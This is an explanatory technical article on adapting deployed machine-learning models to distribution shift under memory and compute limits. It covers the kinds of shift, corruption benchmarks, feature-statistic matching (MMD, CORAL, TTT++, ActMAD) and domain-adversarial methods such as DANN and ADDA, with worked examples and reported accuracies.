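# Adapting deployed models to shifted data under memory and compute limits

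## Why deployed models lose accuracy and what adapting them requires

Most machine-learning models have fixed parameters (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into a prediction) once training ends. For example, a company trains an image classifier on a server, then copies it to a phone or camera and uses it unchanged for a long time. But weather, lighting, microphones and users vary, and accuracy often drops when the inputs stop resembling the training examples. The field of domain adaptation studies how to adjust a model to such a change, mostly without asking anyone to label the new data. On a small device, the adjustment must also use little memory and computing time.

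Models lose accuracy on shifted data because training minimises error only on the training examples. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) explains that a loss function scores how wrong each prediction is, and training selects the parameters with the lowest average loss on a set of examples. If there are enough examples and they fairly represent later data, a low average loss on them implies a low average loss on the later data. This guarantee does not cover data from elsewhere. Kouw and Loog give the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Calibration, vendor and acquisition protocol all change the images, so software trained on images from other scanners would fail on the new ones unless someone annotates a fresh set or the software adapts.

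The source domain is the distribution of the training data, and the target domain is the distribution of the data the model receives after deployment. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. The inputs and possible answers keep the same form, such as images and a fixed list of diagnoses, and only the probabilities change.

### Kinds of shift

The probability that an input x occurs with correct label y is p(x, y), which equals both p(y | x) p(x) and p(x | y) p(y). Each simple kind of shift changes one factor of one of these products and leaves that product's other factor unchanged.

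- **Covariate shift** changes p(x), the mix of inputs, and leaves p(y | x) alone. A bird-recognition app trained on sharp photographs starts to receive blurred ones. A blurred robin is still a robin.
- **Label shift**, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, changes p(y), the proportions of the classes. A factory adopts a better maintenance policy and faults become rarer, though each fault looks the same to the sensors as before.
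- **Concept shift** changes p(y | x), the right answer for a given input. A hospital starts to count as "complications" some outcomes that it used to ignore, so an identical patient now gets a different label.

The distinction decides what data an adaptation method needs. The average loss on the target domain equals an average over source examples in which each example carries the weight

p_target(x, y) / p_source(x, y).

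Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in both domains, so the ratio of the target to the source joint distribution reduces to p_target(x) / p_source(x), which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs from both domains. Under label shift, it reduces to the ratio of class proportions. Under concept shift, it reduces to a ratio of p(y | x) terms, which requires labelled target data to estimate. Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation to concept shift is impossible without such data. Every label-free method therefore assumes that the meaning of the labels has not changed, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

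Real shifts often combine several kinds. Reweighting also helps little if the training set contains almost no foggy photographs, because there are too few to give more weight to. This is one reason methods for neural networks mostly change the model's internal computations instead.

### How large the losses are

Researchers usually measure this loss of accuracy on artificially corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, which cover 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The paper also introduced CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to the small images of CIFAR-10, with ten classes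 and 10,000 test images per condition. Both sets are for testing only, since the corruptions would no longer be new to a model trained on them.

*BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025), a benchmark of adaptation methods for phones and other small devices, tested a ResNet-26, a 26-layer image network, on CIFAR-10-C before any adaptation. At the highest severity, the network classified 26.89% of images correctly with Gaussian noise and 60.55% with fog, compared with 10% for random guessing. It labelled a disproportionate number of the noisy images "frog". Another ResNet-26, trained by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) for *Tent*, had an average error of 40.8% (59.2% accuracy) across the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, which suggests that severe noise is among the more damaging corruptions and severe fog is closer to average.

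A network that does better on clean images can still lose accuracy on corrupted ones. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNet-50 made about 45% fewer errors than the older AlexNet on clean ImageNet images, but only about 23% fewer on corrupted images, averaged over the corruption types.

In these benchmarks, an algorithm produces each corruption and the label never changes, so they test almost pure covariate shift and no concept shift. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a less controlled benchmark. It holds 9,991 images of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Earlier collections had varied only the camera or the way people gathered photographs, and Li and colleagues measured a much larger gap between domains in PACS. Its domains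 range in size from 1,670 photographs to 3,929 sketches, and the classes within them are also uneven, so a model moved from one domain to another may also face some label shift.

Danilowski and colleagues give an example of a deployed model failing in Indonesia's 2024 presidential election, where software read vote counts from phone photographs taken at polling stations. The software failed many times, which they attribute to shifts in conditions such as camera quality and lighting, and the wrong counts caused political turmoil.

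### What a network computes

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using its parameters and passes the result on. The numbers that the intermediate layers compute are the network's features. In an image network, early features may respond to edges, and later ones to shapes or textures that help tell the classes apart. The forward pass runs an input from the first layer to the last and produces a probability for each class. A common loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

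To improve, the network needs to know how each parameter affects the loss. The gradient is the list of those effects, one number per parameter, and the backward pass computes it from the last layer to the first. An update then moves every parameter a small step against its gradient:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient.

Training takes more memory than prediction because the backward pass uses activations saved during the forward pass. It also requires a loss, which is usually computed from the correct label. Label-free methods instead use a loss computed from the inputs alone, such as one that measures how uncertain the model's predictions are.

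Normalisation layers matter more for adaptation than their size suggests. Each layer rescales a feature x to (x − μ) / σ, where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation, then multiplies the result by γ and adds β. The model learns the scale γ and the offset β during training. μ and σ are computed from data, and the two common designs differ in which data they use.

Batch normalisation computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel (one type of feature, measured across the image) over all the inputs in a batch, the group that the network processes together. After training, the layer normally uses averages stored from the source data instead, which may no longer fit when the data shifts. For example, if a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and fog moves it to mean 5 and standard deviation 2, normalising with the stored values gives features with mean 3 and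 standard deviation 2. The next layer was trained on features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Recomputing μ and σ on the foggy images corrects the mismatch with no labels and no backward pass. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports that this step alone raised accuracy by an average of 12.17 percentage points across all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. The correction depends on a batch large and varied enough to give sound estimates, which a phone may not have.

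Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, computes μ and σ across the features of a single input, or of each token in a transformer, so batch size does not affect it. It also stores no source statistics that could be replaced, so adaptation inside such a layer can only change γ and β.

### What each form of adaptation needs

Wang and colleagues sort the settings by the data they use, and the table follows their scheme with source-free adaptation added.

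| Setting | Data needed | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled target data | Before use on the target |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | Before use on the target |
| Test-time training | Labelled source data at first, then unlabelled target data | In training and again during use |
| Source-free domain adaptation | Unlabelled target data | Before use on the target |
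| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled target inputs as they arrive | During use |

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on new labeled examples, and it is the only method in the table that can handle concept shift. The other methods exist because labels are expensive. Source data are often missing as well. A developer may ship a model without them for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and a phone would struggle to store or reprocess ImageNet's 1.2 million training images.

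Adapting a model without its source data loses little accuracy on some shifts and a great deal on others. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Wang and colleagues' method, which uses only target inputs, reached 14.3% error, compared with 16.7% to 18.3% for three methods that also trained on source data. On a harder shift, from MNIST's handwritten digits to SVHN's photographs of house numbers, their method raised the unadapted model's error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a method with access to the source data lowered it to 38.7%.

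Papers use these names less consistently than the table suggests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses "test-time adaptation" as the umbrella term for three lines of work, only one of which is online. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define test-time improvement by when the benefit arrives, excluding benefits that come only through a separate offline pipeline.

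The same method can also run on three schedules. One-off adaptation changes the model once and then freezes it. Periodic adaptation repeats this at intervals. The device stores recent inputs, updates the model when it has resources to spare, and predicts with the frozen model between updates. Continual adaptation updates the model on every batch as long as data arrive. In Wang and colleagues' online version, the network predicts on a batch and then updates, so the change in γ and β helps only from the next batch.

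Published accuracy figures depend on how the model is tested. The usual test adapts a model to one corruption at a time, while the continual test, as *AETTA* (2024) describes it, adapts the same model to all 15 in a fixed order. Danilowski and colleagues argue that periodic updates suit small devices better than either approach, and they score the frozen model on images it did not adapt to. After adapting to 128 noisy images, their most accurate method scored 45.31% on those same images and 37.05% on the full set of 10,000.

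### On the device or on a server

The usual remedy for a data shift is to collect data from many devices, retrain on a server and send out the new model. The most obvious problem is privacy, since devices such as smart glasses record faces, screens and locations that their wearer may not want to send anywhere. The old model also keeps making mistakes until its replacement arrives. The connection may also fail, and *Position Paper* (2026), on adaptive edge AI, treats long offline periods as a normal condition that an adapting device must survive. A device that adapts by itself avoids these problems, but *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) lists its limits as processing power, memory and energy.

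Without labels, a device also has no good way to check the result. It can track only proxies for accuracy, such as the model's confidence, and *Position Paper* warns that drift can make these unreliable too. A server team can label a sample and measure accuracy, so the server is the better choice whenever concept shift is likely, and a strong candidate when many devices share one problem. Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023) designed *Nazar* for problems shared across devices. Each phone flags inputs on which the model's confidence is low and, by default, uploads 1% of its inputs. The server looks for a common cause across the fleet, adapts a version of the model to that cause and sends it back. On photographs taken from cars, accuracy improved by 15% on average over existing approaches.

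Whether a full retraining is worthwhile depends partly on its cost relative to the cost of the model's errors. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) adds up the errors over time and adds a relative cost α = c / (eN) for each retraining, where c is the cost of retraining (including staff, data and deployment risk as well as computing), e is the cost of one error and N is the number of predictions per period. Retraining one model for a whole fleet raises N and so lowers α, which makes retraining easier to justify than it would be for a single user's unusual microphone.

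Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated retraining schedules in which the old model kept serving while its successor trained. When models were frozen between retrainings, retraining at fixed intervals beat waiting for a drift alarm by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points on synthetic data with abrupt or gradual drift. Alarms did better only when old conditions kept returning. If the model also made a small update after every example, no retraining schedule was better than not retraining by a practically significant margin. These results favor continual updates, but they come from linear models that received the true label immediately, whereas a phone adapting to fog gets no labels.

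Some designs split the work of adaptation between the device and another machine. In *Towards Robust and Efficient Cloud-Edge Elastic Model Adaptation via Selective Entropy Distillation* (2024), a small model on the device learns to match the outputs of a large model in the cloud. In *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (Corti, Becker and Saukh, 2026), a pair of smart glasses keeps its images and sends a paired phone only a summary of each frame's spatial frequencies, which can be as small as 192 bytes, against 150,528 for the raw frame. The phone infers which corruptions are present, applies them to clean labelled images it has stored, trains a small part of a copy of the model on the result and sends the changed parameters back to the glasses. On mixtures of ImageNet-C corruptions, this recovered 93% to 95% of the gain from a supervised reference. However, the phone must store labelled source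 data, and it can detect only the ten types of corruption that its designers included.

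## Matching the statistics of source and target features

Recomputing the mean and standard deviation in a batch-normalisation layer makes target features more like source features, but it treats each channel separately and works only in networks that have such layers. A more general approach measures the difference between source and target features as a single number and trains the network to reduce it. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Single-Source Deep Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation*, call such methods discrepancy-based. In their example of how shifted data can reduce accuracy, a ResNet-50 trained on artistic images classified 34.9% of clip-art images correctly, compared with 96.0% for one trained on clip art.

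### Why similar features should help

The usual justification is a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h that chooses between two answers,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The source error is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong. Labelled source data give a direct estimate of it, and ordinary training already lowers it.

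The divergence d(S, T) depends on H, the set of classifiers the model could become. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs in H. Computing it requires inputs from both domains but no labels. Differences that don't affect the output of any classifier in H don't increase the divergence, so two sets of images can look different to a person and still have a small divergence.

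The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. Concept shift makes λ large because no single classifier can be right in both domains when the same input has different correct labels in each.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, that share exceeds their disagreement on source inputs by at most ½ d(S, T). On any source input where h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. With a source error of 5%, a ½ d(S, T) of 10 percentage points and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

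The same bound applies if the classifier receives features instead of raw images. Training can change the features to lower the divergence, while labelled source data keep the source error down. This is the argument for matching source and target features. Its weakness is that λ also changes with the features. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that measuring λ usually requires some target labels. Matching methods therefore reduce the divergence and assume that λ stays small, which is not always true. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a measurement in which λ was much higher on adversarially aligned features than on those of an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50.

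### Maximum mean discrepancy and CORAL

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) began as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008) uses a smooth function that is large on one sample and small on the other. MMD is the difference between the function's average values on the two samples. The set of allowed functions must be rich enough to reveal any difference between the distributions, but restricted enough that MMD can be estimated reliably from finite samples.

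Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, build this set from a kernel k(x, y), a formula that scores how similar two points are. With that choice, nobody has to search for the best function, because MMD reduces to averages of similarities:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are source features, and y and y′ are target features. MMD is large when points resemble others from their own domain more than points from the other domain. The unbiased estimate in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) leaves out comparisons of a point with itself. Comparing every pair takes time that grows with the square of the sample size, though Gretton and colleagues also give approximations whose running time grows linearly.

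CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices instead. For p features, the covariance matrix C has p rows and p columns, with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The loss is

CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4p²),

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. In its earliest form, CORAL was a linear transformation of the source features, applied before training a classifier on them. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method captures only second-order statistics and may miss finer structure in the data.

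A small example shows how MMD and CORAL differ. Suppose a single feature has values −1 and 1 in the source and −2 and 2 in the target. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy, MMD² is the squared difference between the two means. Both means are 0, so MMD² is 0. The sample variances are 2 and 8, so the CORAL loss is (2 − 8)² / 4 = 9.

A different kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / b), would also reveal the difference. With b = 4 and the two values in each domain equally likely, the MMD² is about 0.31. CORAL, however, misses shifts that change only the mean. If the target values were 9 and 11, their variance would again be 2 and the CORAL loss would be 0, although the mean had moved by 10.

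### Deep adaptation networks

Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, added MMD to the training of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They started from a copy already trained on ImageNet. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Labelled source images and unlabelled target images pass through the same network.
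2. The source images give an ordinary classification loss.
3. In each of the three fully connected layers, MMD² compares the source features with the target features.
4. A gradient step lowers the classification loss + w × (the sum of the three MMD² values), where w sets the strength of the matching.

The first three layers stay frozen because their features tend to suit many kinds of image. Fine-tuning updates the next two, but they have no matching loss of their own. Long and colleagues matched the fully connected layers because features there depend most on the original dataset and task.

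The method combines Gaussian kernels of many widths because narrow kernels respond to fine differences between distributions and wide kernels to coarse ones. A separate step repeatedly reweights the kernels to make the source and target domains as distinguishable as possible, while updates to the network make them less distinguishable. To avoid comparing every pair of images, the method estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from groups of two source and two target images.

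The test used Office-31, a set of 4,652 images of 31 kinds of office object from three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam photographs and photographs from a digital SLR camera. AlexNet's accuracy, averaged over the six source-target pairs, was 70.1% without adaptation and 72.9% with it. Adaptation raised accuracy from 61.6% to 68.5% on the Amazon-to-webcam shift but left it at 99.0% on the webcam-to-SLR shift. Versions with only one kernel, or with matching in only one layer, averaged 71.1% to 71.5%. Accuracy rose and then fell as the strength w increased.

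Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, reached 72.1% on the same six shifts by adding the CORAL loss to AlexNet's last layer. They warn against minimising that loss alone, because the network could map every image to the same point, which would match the two covariance matrices perfectly but leave the features with no information about the class. The classification loss on source images prevents this collapse. Training on source labels without the CORAL loss pushed the domains apart, to a CORAL distance at least 100 times as large on the Amazon-to-webcam shift.

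### Replacing the source data with stored statistics

Deep adaptation networks need source images in every training batch, but a deployed phone usually doesn't have them. It can instead use the mean and covariance of the source features, which a developer can compute once, after training, and ship with the model.

Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *TTT++*, do this and then minimise

‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + ‖C_S − C_T‖²,

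where μ_S and C_S are the stored source mean and covariance, and μ_T and C_T come from recent target inputs. In the one-feature example above, this loss is 0 + 36. TTT++ combines it with a self-supervised loss, one that the network can compute from unlabelled images. Liu and colleagues found that the self-supervised loss alone could lower accuracy after a large shift, because the features came to fit the self-supervised task at the expense of the classification. Matching the source statistics limits how far the features can move.

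The stored summary is much smaller than a training set but can still be large for a device. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so a full covariance matrix has about 4.2 million entries and takes about 17 megabytes at 32 bits per entry. TTT++ also matches a second set of features, the output of its self-supervised branch. With 128 features, the covariance matrix for that branch takes only about 66 kilobytes.

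*ActMAD* (Mirza, Jané Soneira and colleagues, 2022) matches means and variances but not covariances, and does so in many layers and separately at each position in the image. In a driving scene, features near the bottom mostly describe road and vehicles, while features near the top describe trees, buildings or sky, and averaging over positions would mix them. The loss for each layer is the sum of the absolute differences between the stored and current means and variances. A gradient step on each batch then updates all the network's parameters. Keeping positions separate takes more storage. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid needs 131,072 stored numbers, compared with 128 if each channel had one mean and one variance.

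Mirza and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, using the 40-layer network WRN-40-2. Its error before adaptation was less than half that of the ResNet-26 in *Tent*, so the gains in the two papers are not directly comparable.

| Adaptation | What it does | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.3% |
| TTT++, online | Matches means and covariances, with self-supervision | 13.6% |
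| Recomputed batch normalisation | Replaces the stored means and variances | 12.1% |
| Tent | Makes predictions more confident | 11.5% |
| ActMAD | Matches means and variances at each position | 10.4% |
| TTT++, offline | As above, with the whole target set available | 9.6% |

Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics needs no backward pass, yet it gained 6.2 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for ActMAD. Online TTT++ did worse than recomputing the statistics. Gradient-based matching is therefore hard to justify on a device with little memory if the image classifier already contains batch normalisation.

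The case for ActMAD is better in object detection. The method needs neither batch normalisation nor class probabilities, so it can adapt a detector, which must locate objects as well as classify them. On a detector trained with the KITTI driving dataset and tested on artificially foggy versions of its images, Mirza and colleagues report a 15.4% improvement over earlier approaches. When they ran the detector through changing weather and back to clear conditions, it regained and even exceeded its original accuracy. Adapting to 3,741 images took about 75 seconds, or 20 milliseconds per image, on an RTX 3090 desktop graphics card, and would take longer on a phone.

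Newer self-supervised methods have outperformed TTT++. *CTA* (2025) reports 83.09% accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 75.87% for TTT++ and 26.86% for an unadapted ResNet-50. CTA updates the whole feature extractor with a self-supervised loss and keeps the classifier frozen. The 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues groups test-time learning under five kinds of feedback signal, from prediction confidence to external tools, and has no separate heading for feature statistics.

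### Sampling from a summary of the source

A single mean and covariance describe the source features as one cluster, but a trained classifier usually separates them into one cluster per class. Rostami and Galstyan (2020), in *Sequential Model Adaptation Using Domain Agnostic Internal Distributions*, store a summary that preserves these clusters. "Sequential" here means that the model trains on the source first and adapts to the target later, without the source data.

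After training on the source, the developer fits a Gaussian mixture to the features just before the classifier. Each class j has a weight π_j (its share of the source examples), a mean μ_j and a covariance C_j. The density of a feature vector z is then

p(z) = π_1 N(z; μ_1, C_1) + … + π_k N(z; μ_k, C_k),

where N is the normal distribution and k is the number of classes. Because the source examples have labels, fitting the mixture takes only averages within each class.

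During adaptation, the algorithm draws artificial feature vectors from this mixture and keeps only those that the classifier labels with more than 99% confidence. Training then minimizes a classification loss on the artificial features together with a matching loss. The classification loss stops the classifier from losing what it learned on the source, and the matching loss pulls the features of real target images towards the artificial ones.

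The matching loss is the sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects both sets of features onto a random direction, so that each feature vector becomes one number, then sorts the two lists and measures the gaps between numbers of equal rank. The distance is the average gap over many directions. In the one-feature example, −1 pairs with −2 and 1 pairs with 2, so both gaps, and the distance, are 1. Rostami and Galstyan chose it because it gives a useful gradient even when the two sets do not overlap. A narrow Gaussian kernel would rate all points in the other domain as almost equally dissimilar, giving little indication of which way to move the features.

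On Office-31, this method raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 75.6% to 88.4%. Even before adaptation, the ResNet-50 was more accurate than both adapted AlexNets from 2015 and 2016, so the better network improved accuracy more than matching did in those early papers. In the same comparison, deep adaptation networks on a ResNet-50 reached 80.4%, and the best method with access to source data reached 90.6%. The gains again came from the harder shifts. From SLR to webcam, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 95.6%, and on two other shifts it varied by several points between runs.

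The method adapts to a stored set of target images before use, so these figures do not measure its performance on a live stream. Its summary can also be large. With 31 classes and 2,048 features, full covariance matrices would take about 520 megabytes, too much for most small devices unless the developer first reduces the number of features.

### Errors from small batches

All these methods estimate target statistics from a limited number of inputs. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1, its average over 4 independent images typically misses the true mean by about 0.5, while its average over 256 images misses it by about 0.06. The matching loss does not distinguish this random error from a real shift, so it would be above zero even on data from the source distribution. Each update would then change the model to cancel a difference that exists only in that batch. Consecutive video frames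 increase the error, since 4 similar frames carry less information than 4 independent images.

Estimating covariances takes even more data. A batch of 128 images can show variation in at most 127 independent directions, so its covariance matrix cannot match that of source features that vary in all 2,048 directions. Liu and colleagues estimate that reliable statistics require at least a handful of examples per class, or more than about 1,000 images for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Mirza and colleagues avoid covariances and higher-order statistics for this reason.

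As one remedy, TTT++ keeps a queue of feature vectors from several recent batches. It adds the newest batch, discards the oldest, and computes the mean and covariance over the whole queue. The network still processes only a small batch at a time. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) compared a queue of 4,096 test samples with single batches of 256 images on CIFAR-10-C and 128 on ImageNet-C. The queue substantially improved the methods that estimate the target distribution. According to an earlier version of the paper (2022), the queue and the repeated updates on it also add computation.

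Whether the queue fits on a device depends on what it stores. A queue of 4,096 samples takes about 34 megabytes if it stores 32-bit feature vectors from a ResNet-50, but about 617 megabytes if it stores uncompressed images of 150,528 bytes each. Passing the samples through the network repeatedly would require storing the images.

A running average needs far less space, because it stores only the current estimate:

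new estimate = (1 − r) × old estimate + r × batch estimate.

If each new batch has weight r = 0.1 in the running average and contains 8 independent images, the random error of the estimated mean eventually falls to that of about 152 images. To estimate variances, the device should average both the features and their squares, then subtract the squared mean from the mean square. Averaging the variances of separate batches would leave out the differences between the batch means. After a sudden change of weather, it takes 22 batches for the old conditions to make up less than 10% of the estimate. A larger r shortens this delay but increases the random error.

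### Matched domains with mixed classes

Even when the statistics are exact, matching them can lead to wrong predictions if the class proportions have changed, because matching removes feature differences caused by that change as well as those caused by a change in appearance. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common in the source, that the classifier makes no errors there, and that 90% of the target images show dogs. If training makes the two feature distributions identical, the classifier will label half the target images "cat", although only 10% show cats, so at least 40% of its predictions will be wrong.

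Matching can fail even when the class proportions are equal. The features of target cats could land exactly where those of source dogs were, and vice versa. MMD and CORAL would then both be 0, and every target prediction would be wrong. In the bound, the source error and the divergence would be zero, but λ would be 1. Later work on adversarial alignment gave a general proof of this kind of failure.

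Class-wise matching compares target features with source features of the same class, such as dogs with dogs. The developer stores separate source statistics for each class, and the method uses pseudo-labels to assign target features to classes. Mirza and colleagues tested one such method, CFA, which updates only the scale and offset parameters of the network's normalisation layers. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 12.0%, compared with 12.1% for recomputed batch normalisation alone. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the figures were 35.5% and 36.5%. The gains are small, but both benchmarks have balanced classes, and class-wise matching should help most when classes are unbalanced.

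The method also depends on the predictions it is meant to improve. If a model misclassifies most noisy images, as the ResNet-26 in *BoTTA* did, matching would pull those images further towards the wrong cluster. Discarding uncertain pseudo-labels reduces this risk but leaves fewer images for each class, and a batch of 128 already omits most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A queue or a running average for each class can also help, but requires more storage. Object detectors need a different approach because CFA's class-wise statistics assume one class per image.

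Rostami and Galstyan's mixture has a component for each class, but their matching loss still compares the target features with the mixture as a whole. The mixture also takes its class weights from the source, so the method has the same problem when class proportions change. Their results fit this explanation. On ImageCLEF-DA, where every class has 50 images in every domain, average accuracy rose from 80.8% to 95.3%, and they suggest that this balance made matching easier. They attribute the less consistent results on Office-31 partly to wrong labels and to images that contain objects from several classes, and propose class-wise alignment as the next improvement.

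## Aligning source and target with an adversary

MMD and CORAL measure the difference between domains with a fixed formula. Adversarial methods replace the formula with a second network, the domain classifier, which learns to distinguish source features from target features. The main network learns features that make this harder.

### Estimating divergence from a classifier's errors

Suppose a domain classifier receives equal numbers of source and target inputs. It answers "target" for a share a of the source inputs and a share b of the target inputs. Its error rate is ε = (a + 1 − b) / 2, so the gap b − a equals 1 − 2ε. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, estimate the divergence between the domains as twice this gap:

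estimated divergence = 2(1 − 2ε).

A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 50%, which gives a divergence of 0. An error of 10% gives 1.6, and a perfect classifier gives 2. The error must be measured on inputs outside the classifier's training set, since a large network could memorise the domain of each training input. A weak classifier may miss a real difference and underestimate the divergence, so Ganin and colleagues want the domain classifier to be able to express every function that the label classifier can.

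Accuracy does not always rise as this estimate falls. Ganin and colleagues classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, treating books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances as separate domains. Features from a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies, raised a small network's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, averaged over 12 shifts. Yet the domains were easier to tell apart using these features than using raw word counts.

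### Domain-adversarial training

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts: a feature extractor, a label classifier and a domain classifier. In the image experiments, each training step works as follows:

1. A batch of 128 images, half labelled source and half unlabelled target, passes through the feature extractor.
2. The label classifier predicts the classes of the source images, which gives a classification loss L_y.
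3. The domain classifier predicts the domain of every image, which gives a domain loss L_d. This needs no human labels, because the developer knows where each image came from.
4. The backward pass updates each classifier to lower its own loss. It updates the feature extractor to lower L_y and raise L_d.

The combined loss is

E = L_y − w L_d,

where w sets the strength of the alignment. The feature extractor and label classifier minimise E while the domain classifier maximises it. Training therefore looks for a saddle point, where neither side can improve by changing only its own parameters.

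For a parameter in the feature extractor, the update is

new value = old value − learning rate × (gradient of L_y − w × gradient of L_d).

Suppose w is 1 and, for one parameter of the extractor, the gradient of the classification loss is 0.3 and that of the domain loss is 0.5. The classification loss alone would lower the parameter, but the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the update raises it. Adding the domain gradient instead of subtracting it would train the extractor to help the domain classifier, making source and target features easier to tell apart.

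A gradient reversal layer performs the subtraction. It sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier, passes features forward unchanged, and multiplies the gradient by −1 during the backward pass. An earlier version, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), multiplies the gradient by −w. The layer has no parameters to learn, so standard training software can run the whole procedure.

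Early in training, the domain classifier's signal is noisy, so Ganin and colleagues raise w gradually:

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The strength is 0 at first, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The developer can discard the domain classifier afterwards, so the adapted model costs no more to run than the original.

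### Separate extractors and conditional alignment

Gradient reversal can stall when the domains are easy to tell apart. Let D be the probability that the domain classifier assigns to "source". For a target image, the classifier's loss is −log(1 − D), which the feature extractor is trained to increase. The gradient of this loss with respect to the classifier's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) has size D. If the classifier is confident and D is 0.01, almost no gradient reaches the extractor when the features most need to change.

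*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng et al., 2017) instead trains the extractor to lower −log D on target images, as if they had come from the source. The gradient then has size 1 − D, or 0.99 in the same example.

ADDA gives each domain its own feature extractor. The developer first trains an extractor and a label classifier on the source data, then freezes both. A copy of the extractor becomes the target extractor, and adversarial training updates only this copy and the domain classifier. Target images then pass through the target extractor and the original label classifier.

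Freezing the source features gives the target extractor a fixed distribution to match. If both distributions moved, the new loss could make training oscillate. But no classification loss constrains the target extractor during adaptation. Only its initialisation helps keep the features of target cats near those of source cats, and Tzeng and colleagues warn that careless initialisation can lead to a degenerate solution.

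*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the domain classifier information about the classes. Its conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) multiplies every feature by every predicted class probability. With features (2, 1) and class probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the domain classifier receives 1.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. When predictions are certain, the averages of these products show the mean features of each class separately. If the two lists were joined instead, their averages would show only the overall mean features and the class proportions.

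With 2,048 features and 31 classes there are 63,488 products, and above 4,096 Long and colleagues switch to a smaller random approximation. They also give uncertain predictions less weight. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) writes the weight as 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the class probabilities. The weight is 2 for a certain prediction and 1.1 for ten equally likely classes.

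Conditioning can guide training towards matching classes, but it cannot detect the complete swap of cats and dogs described earlier. That swap changes the predictions along with the features, so the products of the two still match across the domains.

### Accuracy in the original and later tests

The original DANN experiments showed large gains on some image shifts. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 76.7% on the shift from MNIST digits to the same digits over patches of colour photographs, and from 79.0% to 88.7% on the shift from synthetic to real traffic signs. On the Amazon-to-webcam shift in Office-31, DANN reached 73.0%, compared with 68.5% for deep adaptation networks. DANN did not improve on the unadapted model's accuracy of about 25% on the shift from MNIST to SVHN, where Tent also failed.

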